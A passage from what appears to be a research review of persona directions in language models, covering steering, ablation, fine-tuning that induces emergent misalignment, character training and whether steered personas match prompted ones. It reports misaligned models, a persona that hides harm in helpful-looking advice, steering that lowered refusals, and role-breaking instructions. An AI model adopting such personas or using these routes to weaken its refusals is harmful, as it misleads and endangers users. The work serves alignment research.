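Radwan claims only that the direction has a causal effect while the model runs, and does not claim to have isolated a circuit or the only cause of sentiment classification. Even this claim would be more convincing with the models' own answers, especially since adding the axis had almost no effect on the sentiment of text from Qwen models, including Qwen3 8B, where removing it had the largest effect. Qwen may need both the axis and something else to write positive text, or perhaps only the probe needed the axis. Asking the model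 to classify the sentences itself after the axis is removed would help decide between these explanations.

### Necessary heads that did not transfer their role

Even when removing a component damages a model's behaviour, the experiment doesn't show what that component contributed. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this with attention heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks that included arithmetic, comparing numbers, and adding or subtracting clock times.

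In Qwen's clock-time task, removing five selected heads cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of about 6.5, compared with at most 1.6 on other tasks. A simple probe could extract information about the task from the heads' activations. Restoring the most important head's normal activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. A researcher might reasonably have concluded that this head carries the information about whether to add or subtract.

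Quirke tested that role by moving the head's activations from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. This made the addition prompt's answer about 3.4 times as likely. But moving the activations between prompts that asked for the same operation made the source prompt's answer about 3.8 times as likely, so the head had carried over broad context from the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

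None of the heads that Quirke put through this test cleanly transferred a computation. Quirke ran the full version on only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, and does not conclude that transferable instructions are absent. The method could detect a known task vector in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, where adding the vector raised success from 27 to 80 per cent. The same vector failed to override an explicit instruction, so a transfer may fail only because the prompt is too strong.

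The equivalent test for a persona would take activations from a conversation in which the model flatters a poet and insert them while the model reviews a business plan. If the review became more flattering, the activations might have carried either sycophancy or the emotional tone of a conversation about poetry. Activations from a candid conversation about the same poem would be the control. Steering vectors that work on new topics already pass part of this test, though they may still contain context shared by all the flattering examples.

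## Did training put the trait there?

A direction can carry a trait in a finished model even if post-training created neither. For example, the base model may already have used the direction to write flatterers in fiction, and post-training may only have made the Assistant use it too. That model can end up with the same behaviour and activations as one in which post-training created the direction, so a researcher needs the base model to tell the two apart.

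### Creating, moving and connecting

Training can give a model a trait in at least three ways. It can create a direction, meaning that later layers start responding to position along it. It can move the model's default position along a direction that those layers already used. Or it can connect an existing direction to a new situation, so that the model moves along it when a user shares a poem, for instance, but not when they ask for a recipe.

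Suppose flattery equals k × p, where p is the projection onto the direction and k is how strongly the later layers respond to it. Before training, the model never flatters. In the "create" case, p is already 3 but k is 0, and training raises k to 2. In the "move" case, k is already 2 but p is 0, and training raises p to 3 in every conversation. The "connect" case starts the same way as the "move" case, but training raises p to 3 only for poems.

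| | Create | Move | Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model's flattery about a poem | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, with one unit of the vector added | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, with the direction ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in projection during training, for a poem | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Change in projection during training, for a recipe | 0 | +3 | 0 |
| Finished model's flattery about a poem, with the change subtracted | 6 | 0 | 0 |
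| Earlier model's flattery about a poem, with 3 units added | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Steering and ablating the finished model give the same results in all three cases. Tests on recipes would show that in the "connect" case the flattery is limited to poems, but not that training was responsible. The rows that separate the cases all use the earlier model. Real training can also do all three at once, so the answer may be a matter of degree.

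### How steering can imitate training

A steering vector can have exactly the same effect as a change to the weights. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives the algebra for a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, called the bias:

Wh + b + mv = Wh + (b + mv)

Adding m units of a steering vector v to a layer's output has the same effect as training the layer's bias to a new value. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) argues that fine-tuning is equivalent to steering if it adds a constant vector along an existing persona direction. Successful steering shows that training could have produced the trait this way. But fine-tuning usually also changes the weight matrix W, and then the vector it adds depends on the input.

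Failing to reproduce a trained trait by steering isn't informative either, because the researcher may have used the wrong vector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted directions with trained vectors, one for each layer, on nine behaviours in 18 models. The trained vectors averaged 0.68, while the best extracted direction scored 0.17. For traits, the scores were 0.45 and 0.20. A constant shift can evidently have a much larger effect than the usual subtraction of averages suggests.

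### Comparing the model before and after training

A researcher who has the models from before and after training can measure the default projection in each, subtract the difference from the trained model, and add it to the earlier one. If the trait returns to its old level in the trained model and reaches its new level in the earlier one, training probably worked mainly by shifting the model's activations along the direction. Both interventions need a random control of the same size.

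The measurement also needs a control model, fine-tuned by the same method on harmless data. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on insecure code and on secure code. The models trained on either dataset all moved back towards the base model to a similar extent (cosine similarities of −0.75 to −0.80). Without the secure-code models, a researcher might have attributed this movement to the insecure code.

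Another problem is that training changes the text a model writes, and different text produces different activations even with the same weights. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) separates the effect of the text from the effect of the weights by running the trained model's responses through the original model. For one fine-tuned model, the responses had moved only 0.06 standard deviations away from the Assistant when measured in the original model, but 0.63 when measured in the fine-tuned model, so whether it stayed near the Assistant depends on which model is used for the measurement.

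Changes in projection often accompany changes in character. Chen and colleagues report in *Persona Vectors* that personality changes after fine-tuning correlate with shifts along the matching vectors. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, found that training examples with larger shifts along an "evil" vector led to stronger expression of the trait. But evil text projects higher on an evil vector regardless of why the model wrote it, so these correlations don't show that the shift caused the change in character.

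Reversing the shift is a better test if the reversal is the same size as the shift. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined sparse-autoencoder features that had become less active in misaligned models. Strengthening some of these features made the models behave well again. However, the researchers strengthened every feature by 0.4 times the typical activation size, however much fine-tuning had weakened it, so they may have added a new push towards good behaviour as well as restoring what fine-tuning had removed.

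An experiment by Herbster and colleagues shows that this concern is realistic. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent and raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. They then steered it towards honesty with a vector from the original model. Two steering methods raised honesty to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, well above where it had started, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of answers were still misaligned, about half the rate before steering.

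Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction. Their result shows that the old vector still works in the new model, but a vector can work well even when it is some distance from the best direction.

### Blocking a persona subspace during fine-tuning

Nadaf comes closest to the full comparison, using a subspace from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that separates reckless speakers from cautious ones. Nadaf saved the subspace before producing any misaligned model, so the fine-tuning results could not influence the choice. Extracting subspaces separately for medicine, finance, sport and code gave an average overlap of 0.513, where 1 means identical and random subspaces would score 0.00078. About 82 per cent of their shared core lay outside a similar core for writing style, so the differences between reckless and cautious speakers were not mainly stylistic.

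Nadaf then intervened on this subspace during fine-tuning on narrow bad data, after that fine-tuning, and in the model that had received no such fine-tuning. The misalignment rates are averages over 83 groups of related prompts.

| Intervention | Result for the persona subspace | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from activations throughout fine-tuning | Misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | Random subspace: 27.5% |
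| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappears | Random subspace: almost no change |
| Remove it from weight gradients throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | No removal: 26.7% |
| Add it to the original model at five rising doses | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% misaligned | Random vector of the same size: no misalignment |

The last row is strong evidence that fine-tuning did not have to create the link between this subspace and misaligned behaviour. The original model already produced bad answers when Nadaf steered it strongly enough, and at least 98 per cent of its responses were coherent at every dose in the table. In terms of the toy model, k was above 0 before fine-tuning. At the highest dose, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one. But Nadaf tried a range of doses rather than adding the shift that fine-tuning had caused,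 so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fine-tuned model's behaviour that shift explains.

Fine-tuning also seems to have needed the subspace to make the model broadly misaligned, even though most of the misalignment survived its removal afterwards.

Nadaf's result for weight gradients looks puzzling, because fine-tuning works by changing weights. The gradient determines how the optimiser changes each weight, and Nadaf removed the part that would have made two kinds of matrix write more into the subspace. One possible explanation is that earlier layers still learned to send different inputs to later ones, which then wrote into the subspace using their existing weights. This would fit the "move" and "connect" cases better than "create". The comparison with removing the subspace from activations isn't exact, because fine-tuning could change seven kinds of matrix in that experiment and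 only two in this one.

#### Did the connection exist before fine-tuning?

Nadaf looked for a link between bad data and broad misalignment in the first step of fine-tuning. The experiment used the same insecure code in two settings, once as the answer to an ordinary request and once as material for a security lesson. For each, Nadaf calculated how the first weight update would change the model's preference for misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The ordinary request raised this preference about 7 per cent more than the security lesson did, and raised it more in 69 per cent of the 75 groups of questions.

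Because the code was identical, the model must already have treated the apparent intent behind it as relevant to unrelated questions. But this explains little of the movement. An update from ordinary, harmless conversations pointed more strongly towards misaligned answers than the insecure-code update did (cosine similarities of 0.0233 and 0.0192). The effect of intent also didn't carry over to the models' own answers. After 375 steps, models trained in the ordinary setting gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for those trained in the educational setting.

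#### What else might the removal have blocked?

The fall to 0.0 per cent is hard to interpret, mainly because the model also stopped learning what the data was meant to teach. Nadaf measured how far each model adopted the narrow bad behaviour in its training data, and this score fell from 0.902 to 0.000 when the subspace was removed. A model that never learns to give bad advice on one subject has nothing to generalise to others. Nadaf notes that the two scores come from the same judgement of alignment, so anything that makes answers look better will lower both. Removing the subspace might have blocked a misaligned persona in particular, or left the model unable to write as any bad character.

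Nadaf ruled out one general explanation for why removing the subspace worked. The subspace overlapped with the model's Assistant direction (average cosine 0.565), so removing it might have disrupted ordinary assistant behaviour. But misalignment was still 0.0 per cent when Nadaf took the Assistant direction out of the subspace and repeated the experiment. The removal could still have damaged some other general ability.

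The random control may also have been too weak, because four random dimensions contain less than 0.1 per cent of a typical activation's squared length in this model. Nadaf did not run a control that removed as much of the activation as the persona subspace did.

The results also all come from one model of moderate size that had already been post-trained. They show that bad fine-tuning used structure that already existed, but not whether pretraining or post-training had put it there. Nadaf thinks the most valuable next measurement would be to repeat the extraction on a base model or on checkpoints from post-training.

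Nadaf also assumes that a misaligned model has adopted a different character. Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose instead that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to simulate characters, tell them apart and keep them consistent. They test this by having models answer a moral questionnaire in different roles and measuring how much the answers vary between roles and within each one. If they are right, some misbehaviour comes from a model that can no longer keep its character consistent, and measuring how far it moved along a persona direction would not detect this.

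### When the training method changes the answer

Drake and Eberstadt show that the same data can affect a model differently depending on the training method. Full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. LoRA, which uses less compute, adds a restricted change to the weights, and its "rank" sets how complex that change can be. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on insecure code with each method and measured whether its activations moved towards or away from a misaligned persona.

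| Training method | Misaligned answers | Movement along the persona direction (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

They suggest that a low-rank change is too limited to encode insecure coding as a separate skill, so training uses the existing persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has room to learn the skill separately. The LoRA measurements support this, because models trained on secure code by the same method hardly moved along the direction. The negative value for full fine-tuning is weaker evidence about the effect of insecure code, because full fine-tuning on secure code moved the model away from the persona by about as much.

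The shortcut explanation doesn't cover every case. Smaller Qwen models showed no peak in misalignment at low rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice also produced misalignment of about 22 per cent, and Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to the data already being closer to broad misalignment.

They also added the persona direction to a model with the same pretraining but not the same fine-tuning. This raised misalignment to 2.83 per cent, compared with about 1.1 per cent for random directions. The effect is specific but small, and much weaker than the one Nadaf got from a four-dimensional subspace.

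They also removed the direction during training, and their result answers part of the objection to Nadaf's. They trained the model on insecure code with LoRA and stopped removing the direction before testing. Misalignment was 1.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent when they removed a random direction instead, and the model still wrote insecure code almost as often (8.0 against 10.4 per cent). Blocking the persona therefore reduced broad misbehaviour without preventing the model from learning the narrow task. But the experiment used only one training run per condition, and the reduction was much smaller in absolute terms than Nadaf's.

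#### Why pushing away from a persona can strengthen it

Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result. They fine-tuned a 7B model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona by subtracting the misalignment vector from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent on average over three runs, whereas it was 15.5 to 19.4 per cent when they subtracted random vectors instead.

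They explain this as compensation. Suppose the bad data is easiest to fit when the projection is 3. If the researcher subtracts 2 throughout training, training must raise the projection the weights produce to 5 to reach 3. When the subtraction stops, the projection is 5, and the model is more misaligned than it would have been without the intervention. Ablation, by contrast, sets the projection to 0 whatever the weights produce, so producing a larger projection would not improve the fit.

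Random vectors did not cause the compensation, so training on this data evidently pushed the model along something close to the persona direction. But steering towards the persona while training on code did not produce broad misalignment, so a direction can be involved in learning a trait without being all that the model has to learn.

### Was the structure there before post-training?

One way to investigate whether post-training created the machinery behind a trait is to look for it in base models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that persona vectors form early in pretraining and still work in the finished assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the Assistant direction affects base models too. Drake and Eberstadt could distinguish misaligned from aligned responses in base Qwen, with an AUC of about 0.89 (0.5 is chance).

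It is less clear whether the base model can act on what it represents. Drake and Eberstadt write that steering base Qwen towards the persona mostly damaged its text, and they infer that only instruction-tuned models can express it. But in a later test with recalibrated doses, the base model expressed misalignment when they added the direction, while two instruction-tuned models resisted. The choice of dose could explain the disagreement, so the two tests don't establish that post-training is needed to express the persona.

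The stages of post-training may have different effects. OLMo-3-7B first went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example responses, and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added vectors from the base model at each stage. The "impolite" vector became less effective after SFT, but "evil" and "sycophantic" weakened only after DPO. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little further difference. These measurements show how strongly each model responds to a vector (k in the toy model), but not the model's default position.

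Sycophancy is an example of post-training strengthening a mechanism the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares base Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version on multiple-choice questions where the prompt states a wrong answer. Instruction tuning barely changed the attention heads that retrieve the right answer, while the heads that carry the stated opinion had a larger effect in the tuned version. The two models required different prompts because a phrase like "I believe" does not clearly refer to a user in a base model. The base model's prompt asserted the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, so the model may have been repeating a claim rather than deferring to someone.

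Abilities related to the self are the best candidates for something new that training created. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reviews work on 32B OLMo models in which the ability to notice a concept that researchers had injected first appeared at DPO. The ability to recognise the model's own writing appeared at SFT, but only in the assistant's turn, and DPO extended it beyond that turn. This extension looks like the "connect" case. These results don't establish that training created a new direction, though, because the model may have represented the relevant information before the ability appeared in its behaviour.

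### Three training methods and one direction

In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) carried out much of the before-and-after comparison for a behaviour unrelated to personality, which was whether a model follows its prompt when the prompt contradicts what it remembers, for example about a historical fact. Before training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they computed a direction by subtracting its average activation when it relied on memory from its average activation when it followed the prompt. They then trained nine versions of the model with SFT, DPO or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question.

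DPO produced the largest gains, and GRPO produced very small ones. Adding the original direction to the starting model recovered 35 per cent of DPO's gain at a dose that passed the checks for side effects. Directions extracted from trained models were close to the original, with cosine similarities of at least 0.915. During DPO, the similarity stayed at or above 0.968 while the behaviour improved. These results fit the idea that training moves a model along an existing direction, but they leave most of DPO's gain unexplained.

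Subtracting the direction also reduced the behaviour in the trained models, but the amount subtracted was too large for this to count as undoing the training. After subtraction, the SFT model trained on conflicting information followed the prompt in 26.7 per cent of cases, whereas the starting model did so in 46.0 per cent even with a random vector added. The subtraction must therefore have removed some of the ability the model had before training, as well as whatever training had added.

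Gupta and Gupta also identified the eight most important attention heads in each version they examined. Seven or eight of them were the same as in the starting model, and none were used in a memory task. This shows that training preserved the mechanism, but the overlap was just as high in the GRPO models, which hardly improved, so it is poor evidence that the gains came from those heads.

As in Nadaf's study, "pre-existing" means present in a model that had already been post-trained. The behaviour is also much simpler than a persona, because the model only selects which of two sources to answer from.

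### What an audit of the finished model can add

A trait that appears by default may not come from post-training. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* sorts 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b by how strongly the model shows them without steering and how much steering increases them. A "natural" trait scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. An "intractable" trait starts below 70 and steering barely changes it, or the researchers can't extract a usable vector for it.

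In Qwen, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 29 were natural and 18 were steerable. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, were natural in both models. A psychologist judged which of 17 clinician traits were desirable, and the models' defaults matched those judgments on 16. The researchers conclude that defaults follow the norms developers trained the models towards.

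Training could plausibly have put the trait there, but the audit did not include either model's base version. Most written advice from clinicians is probably empathetic and trustworthy rather than intrusive, so a base model might have similar defaults when someone writes to it as a patient. The categories also partly reflect the scale. A trait that scores 95 without steering can gain at most 5 points, so it counts as natural even if the model responds strongly to the direction.

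The audit gives better evidence about traits that training appears to have removed. The researchers could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the examples. When they added a vector from a fine-tuned variant to the original model, the trait appeared, and the remaining refusals were in the model's written reasoning. Failure to extract a vector therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the mechanisms for a trait. Safety training may have blocked the usual ways of triggering the trait while leaving later layers able to respond to the vector.

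### Does character training work through persona directions?

Most experiments on personas concern bad behaviour that appears by accident, but claims about a model's identity depend more on character training, where developers choose the personality. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied a similar kind of training in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They taught Llama 3.1 8B traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence by changing 5 per cent of the prompts in its SFT and DPO data. When they used a trait's direction to steer the model towards that trait during training, the model learned less of it.

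This is the reverse of the compensation that Drake and Eberstadt observed. If fitting the data requires a projection of 3 and steering already supplies 2, training only has to change the weights enough to add 1. But the result doesn't establish that training normally works through the direction. Changing the reward, or using a prompt that asked for the trait during training, also reduced learning. A model that is already made to show the trait has less to learn, whatever internal mechanism it would have used to learn it. The experiment compared these methods with ordinary training, but not with steering along a random direction.

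*Persona Cartography* (2026) trained LoRA adapters, small add-ons to a model's weights, to raise or lower each of the Big Five personality traits. It also trained a control adapter with the same procedure but with instructions not to vary any of the five. The control still changed the model. For example, it affected how often Llama 3.1 8B apologised after a user wrongly corrected it, by almost as much as the adapter for greater agreeableness did. Without such a control, a researcher comparing a character-trained model with its original would have attributed that change to the chosen character.

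The adapters also worked on a model whose weights were only a quarter of the way from the base model to the instruction-tuned one, so the traits don't seem to require a fully formed Assistant. Test scores got worse closer to the base model, but the researchers could not tell whether the adapters had stopped working or the model could no longer answer the questionnaire.

Neither study took a persona direction from the original model, blocked it throughout character training, and compared the result with that of blocking a random direction. Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence that training works through persona directions comes mainly from models that learned to misbehave.

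## Is a steered persona the same as a prompted or a trained one?

Many arguments about a model's identity rely on the assumption that findings about a steered persona also apply to a prompted or trained one. For example, a researcher might steer a model into sarcasm, see that it stays sarcastic when users object, and conclude that a trained sarcastic persona would be just as stable. That conclusion holds only if the two personas behave alike in other ways and persist for the same reason. Studies that compare the methods directly give reasons to doubt both conditions.

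### Where each method stores the persona

*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) explains that a language model can keep information in its weights, which change only through training or editing, or in its context, which disappears when the session ends. Training puts a persona in the weights, and a prompt puts it in the context. Steering does neither, so once the researcher stops adding the vector, the only trace of the persona is in the conversation so far.

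Suppose a model's sarcasm equals the projection of its activations onto one direction, and a prompt, a steering vector or training can each raise that projection from 0 to 3.

| Situation | Prompted | Steered | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The user says to ignore earlier instructions about style, and the model complies | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The researcher takes away the prompt or the vector | 0 | 0 | 3 |

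The user's request cancels the prompted model's instruction to be sarcastic. The steered model has no such instruction, so its persona looks as stable as the trained one until the researcher removes the vector. Real requests can also describe a different persona, and this can override steering, as it did with Frising and Balcells' Big Five vectors.

### Training 11 characters into small models

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared steering, prompting and training on 11 personas. Some were mainly ways of speaking, such as sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant. Others concerned values, including a "loving" persona, a "flourishing" persona devoted to the good of humanity, and a "misaligned" persona that hides harm in helpful-looking advice. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, all already post-trained as assistants.

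For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous one. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt, while the small model answered the same prompts without it. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers. They left the constitution out of the training data, so the small model learned to show the persona without instructions.

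In the next stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as diary entries and Wikipedia-style biographies, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on this material, hoping to teach it details of the character that the constitution had left out.

Maiya and colleagues measured the change in character by telling each model to adopt one of two traits without revealing its choice, then using a judge model to identify the trait. Repeating this with about 150 traits gave a ranking of each model's preferences. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Training also made models less likely to choose traits opposed to the constitution, such as arrogance in the loving persona.

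### Telling the models to drop the act

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make models drop each persona. They took 500 prompts and added one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier predicted which of the 11 personas each response came from. They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Prompted personas broke easily, and the models often went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steered personas held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but they held up poorly in Qwen. Fully trained personas did best on average, ahead of models given only the preference training.

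But the eight instructions ask for different things. Some ask for the model's own manner, such as "Only respond in a way that feels most like you." A model trained to be sarcastic follows that instruction by staying sarcastic. Others ask for a neutral tone, or for the style of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, and a model that stays sarcastic disobeys them. One tells the model to ignore previous stylistic instructions, which only the prompted model has. When the prompted model then returns to its ordinary manner, it is correctly following the user's instruction, so the change isn't a sign that the persona was shallow.

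The reported scores are averages over all eight instructions. Separate scores for each instruction would show whether training only replaced the model's default manner or also made the model worse at adopting another on request.

### Does staying in character measure depth?

Maiya and colleagues interpret robustness as a sign of depth. They argue that a trait learned more deeply than role-play should change how the assistant behaves outside role-play. This is reasonable for the trained models, which had no persona instructions to follow. But it doesn't work for steering, because the researchers kept adding the vector while the model read the instruction and wrote its answer. The steered persona's persistence therefore doesn't show what the model would have kept without the vector.

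Qwen's persona may have looked shallow mainly because the steering was too weak. The researchers set the steering strength by hand for each model, using constants of 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. They aimed for similar responses across the models but judged this by manual testing, so Qwen's vectors may have had less effect. With a higher constant, the same persona might have looked deeper.

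Another difficulty is that Maiya and colleagues trained the classifier on ordinary responses from all the methods they were comparing, so it could learn each method's quirks along with the personas. In one example, a steered, sarcastic Llama answered a question about vaccines in block capitals with very long hyphenated phrases. A classifier that learned to label such text "sarcastic" would keep doing so under pressure, even if little recognisable sarcasm remained. Half of the methods in its training data were versions of the fine-tuned model, which could also have made it better at recognising personas as fine-tuned models express them.

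It also had no label for an ordinary assistant, so a model that dropped its persona completely would still get one of the 11 labels, and some of those guesses would be right by chance. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced each response would be a better check.

### Coherence and out-of-character openings

Next, the researchers compared coherence by having a judge model choose the more coherent of two responses to the same prompt, taking the intended persona into account. They kept only judgements that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the pair. They also tested whether a model could recover its persona after an out-of-character opening. The original model, without character training, answered a user's first message. The user then said "Tell me more", and a trained model wrote the second answer.

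| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained response more coherent than steered | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Trained response more coherent than prompted | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| In-character score (F1) after the opening, preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| In-character score (F1) after the opening, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The coherence judge was GLM 4.5 Air, whose answers the small models had learned to imitate, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own. Imitating a larger model could also have made the trained responses more coherent whatever the persona, a benefit the prompted and steered models lacked. The trained models' advantage over steering is probably too large for these two problems to explain entirely, and steering has damaged coherence in many other experiments, but the size of the advantage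 is uncertain.

The test with an out-of-character opening is better evidence of durability, because the conversation gave the model a reason to continue as an ordinary assistant and included no request for the persona. But "Tell me more" puts little pressure on a model. The researchers also ran this test only on trained models, so it can't show that training produces a more durable persona than steering or prompting.

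It also doesn't show that self-reflection in particular made the persona more durable. The preference data contained only single exchanges, whereas the later stage added ten-turn conversations and millions more tokens of training. Practice with long conversations or the extra training could account for the higher scores. Training another model on ordinary long conversations written in the same persona would help separate these explanations.

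### Harder tests of trained character

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested trained traits under more pressure. The OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Examples targeting these traits made up 5 per cent of the training data. A comparison model had the same amount of training on standard data alone.

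They then added persona prompts designed to produce bad behaviour, and measured average alignment scores on five health and mental-health tests.

| Added prompt | Comparison model | Model trained on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical persona | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Persona giving disallowed mental-health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Helpful medical persona | 0.483 | 0.548 |

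The harmful personas lowered the trained model's scores much less than the other model's, but the helpful one raised both models' scores by about the same amount. The trained model therefore still responded to persona prompts in general. Maiya and colleagues' test has no such comparison, so it can't distinguish a stable character from a general resistance to changing manner.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the score of the model trained on beneficial traits fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for another model. But here the other model had not been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers acknowledge that a large amount of it might make behaviour harder to change, whatever traits it rewards.

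A trained persona can also weaken over a long conversation. *OSPD* (2026) measured how consistently models kept to a persona as conversations grew from 10 to 60 turns. Consistency fell from 82.0 to 60.0 for models trained with supervised fine-tuning, from 86.0 to 74.0 for those trained with reinforcement learning on conversations, and only from 88.2 to 83.0 for those trained with the paper's own method, in which a model learns from long conversations it has generated itself. The models' prompts also briefly described the persona, so training and instructions together did not prevent drift.

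### A conscientious persona that was safe only when prompted

The other assumption is that a steered persona behaves like a prompted one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persona Non Grata* with 24 personas defined by high or low levels of the Big Five traits, plus a neutral baseline. They produced each persona both with a short system prompt and by steering. To steer, they computed a vector for each trait from 200 pairs of contrasting sentences, and summed the vectors when a persona combined several traits. They then gave the models about 380 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to identify unsafe answers.

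In Llama 3.1 8B, a conscientious and agreeable persona gave unsafe answers 3.8 per cent of the time when it came from a prompt and 81.8 per cent when it came from steering. When a user asked how to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted version refused, while the steered version called plagiarism "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began listing strategies. A careless persona gave unsafe answers less often when steered (29.5 per cent) than when prompted (41.4 per cent).

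Steering may have produced a more extreme version of the persona than prompting did. To check this, Li and colleagues had a judge model rate the personas' traits in answers to 50 everyday questions, and looked for the steering strength that best matched the prompts across three personas. The best match was a strength of 1, which they had already used, although 0.75 matched slightly better for the conscientious persona alone. But in a smaller test, the conscientious persona was more dangerous than the careless one at all five strengths tested, so the reversal doesn't seem to depend on steering too strongly.

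This is strong evidence against treating the two personas as interchangeable, at least in Llama. They scored about the same on the intended traits but behaved very differently when the request was harmful. A study that measured only conscientiousness and agreeableness would have missed the difference. Bas and Novak found that steering scored slightly higher than prompting on personality traits, but similar trait scores don't show that the two methods produced the same character.

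Prompting and steering can also differ in how they affect traits they don't target. *Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored each method by subtracting the average change in unintended Big Five traits from the change in the intended one. In open-ended answers from Qwen3 30B, prompting scored 0.260 and steering −0.926, so steering changed the other traits more than the one it targeted. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting scored −0.524 and steering −0.874. Prompting also had side effects, but it changed the other traits less.

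### Do the trait vectors point away from refusal?

Li and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for the reversal. In Llama, the conscientiousness vector points partly away from the direction that controls refusal, so adding it makes the model less likely to refuse, regardless of what "conscientious" ordinarily means. A prompt instead lets the model use what it has learned about how conscientious people respond to such requests.

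Their results for single traits provide a test of this explanation. If it were complete, adding a vector that points away from refusal should make the model less safe, and subtracting it should make the model safer. The table gives each vector's average cosine similarity to the refusal direction and the rate of unsafe answers after steering towards each end of the trait. With a neutral prompt and no steering, 3.3 per cent of answers were unsafe.

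| Trait | Similarity to refusal direction | Unsafe, steered high | Unsafe, steered low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The similarity correctly predicts which end of the trait is less safe for four of the five traits. The exception is extraversion, where the similarity is close to zero. But steering in either direction made the model less safe for every trait. Subtracting the conscientiousness vector should have moved activations towards refusal, yet the rate of unsafe answers rose to nearly nine times the neutral rate. Steering may have weakened refusals by disturbing the model in general, with the similarity adding to or reducing that effect, but Li and colleagues report no control with random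 vectors to test this.

The reversal is also less general than the most striking example suggests. Across all 24 personas in Llama, those that were more dangerous when prompted tended to be less dangerous when steered, but the correlation was only −0.37 (p = 0.074). Li and colleagues found a similar reversal for the conscientious persona in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, but no overall reversal in Gemma 3 27B, where all the steered personas gave unsafe answers about 10 per cent of the time.

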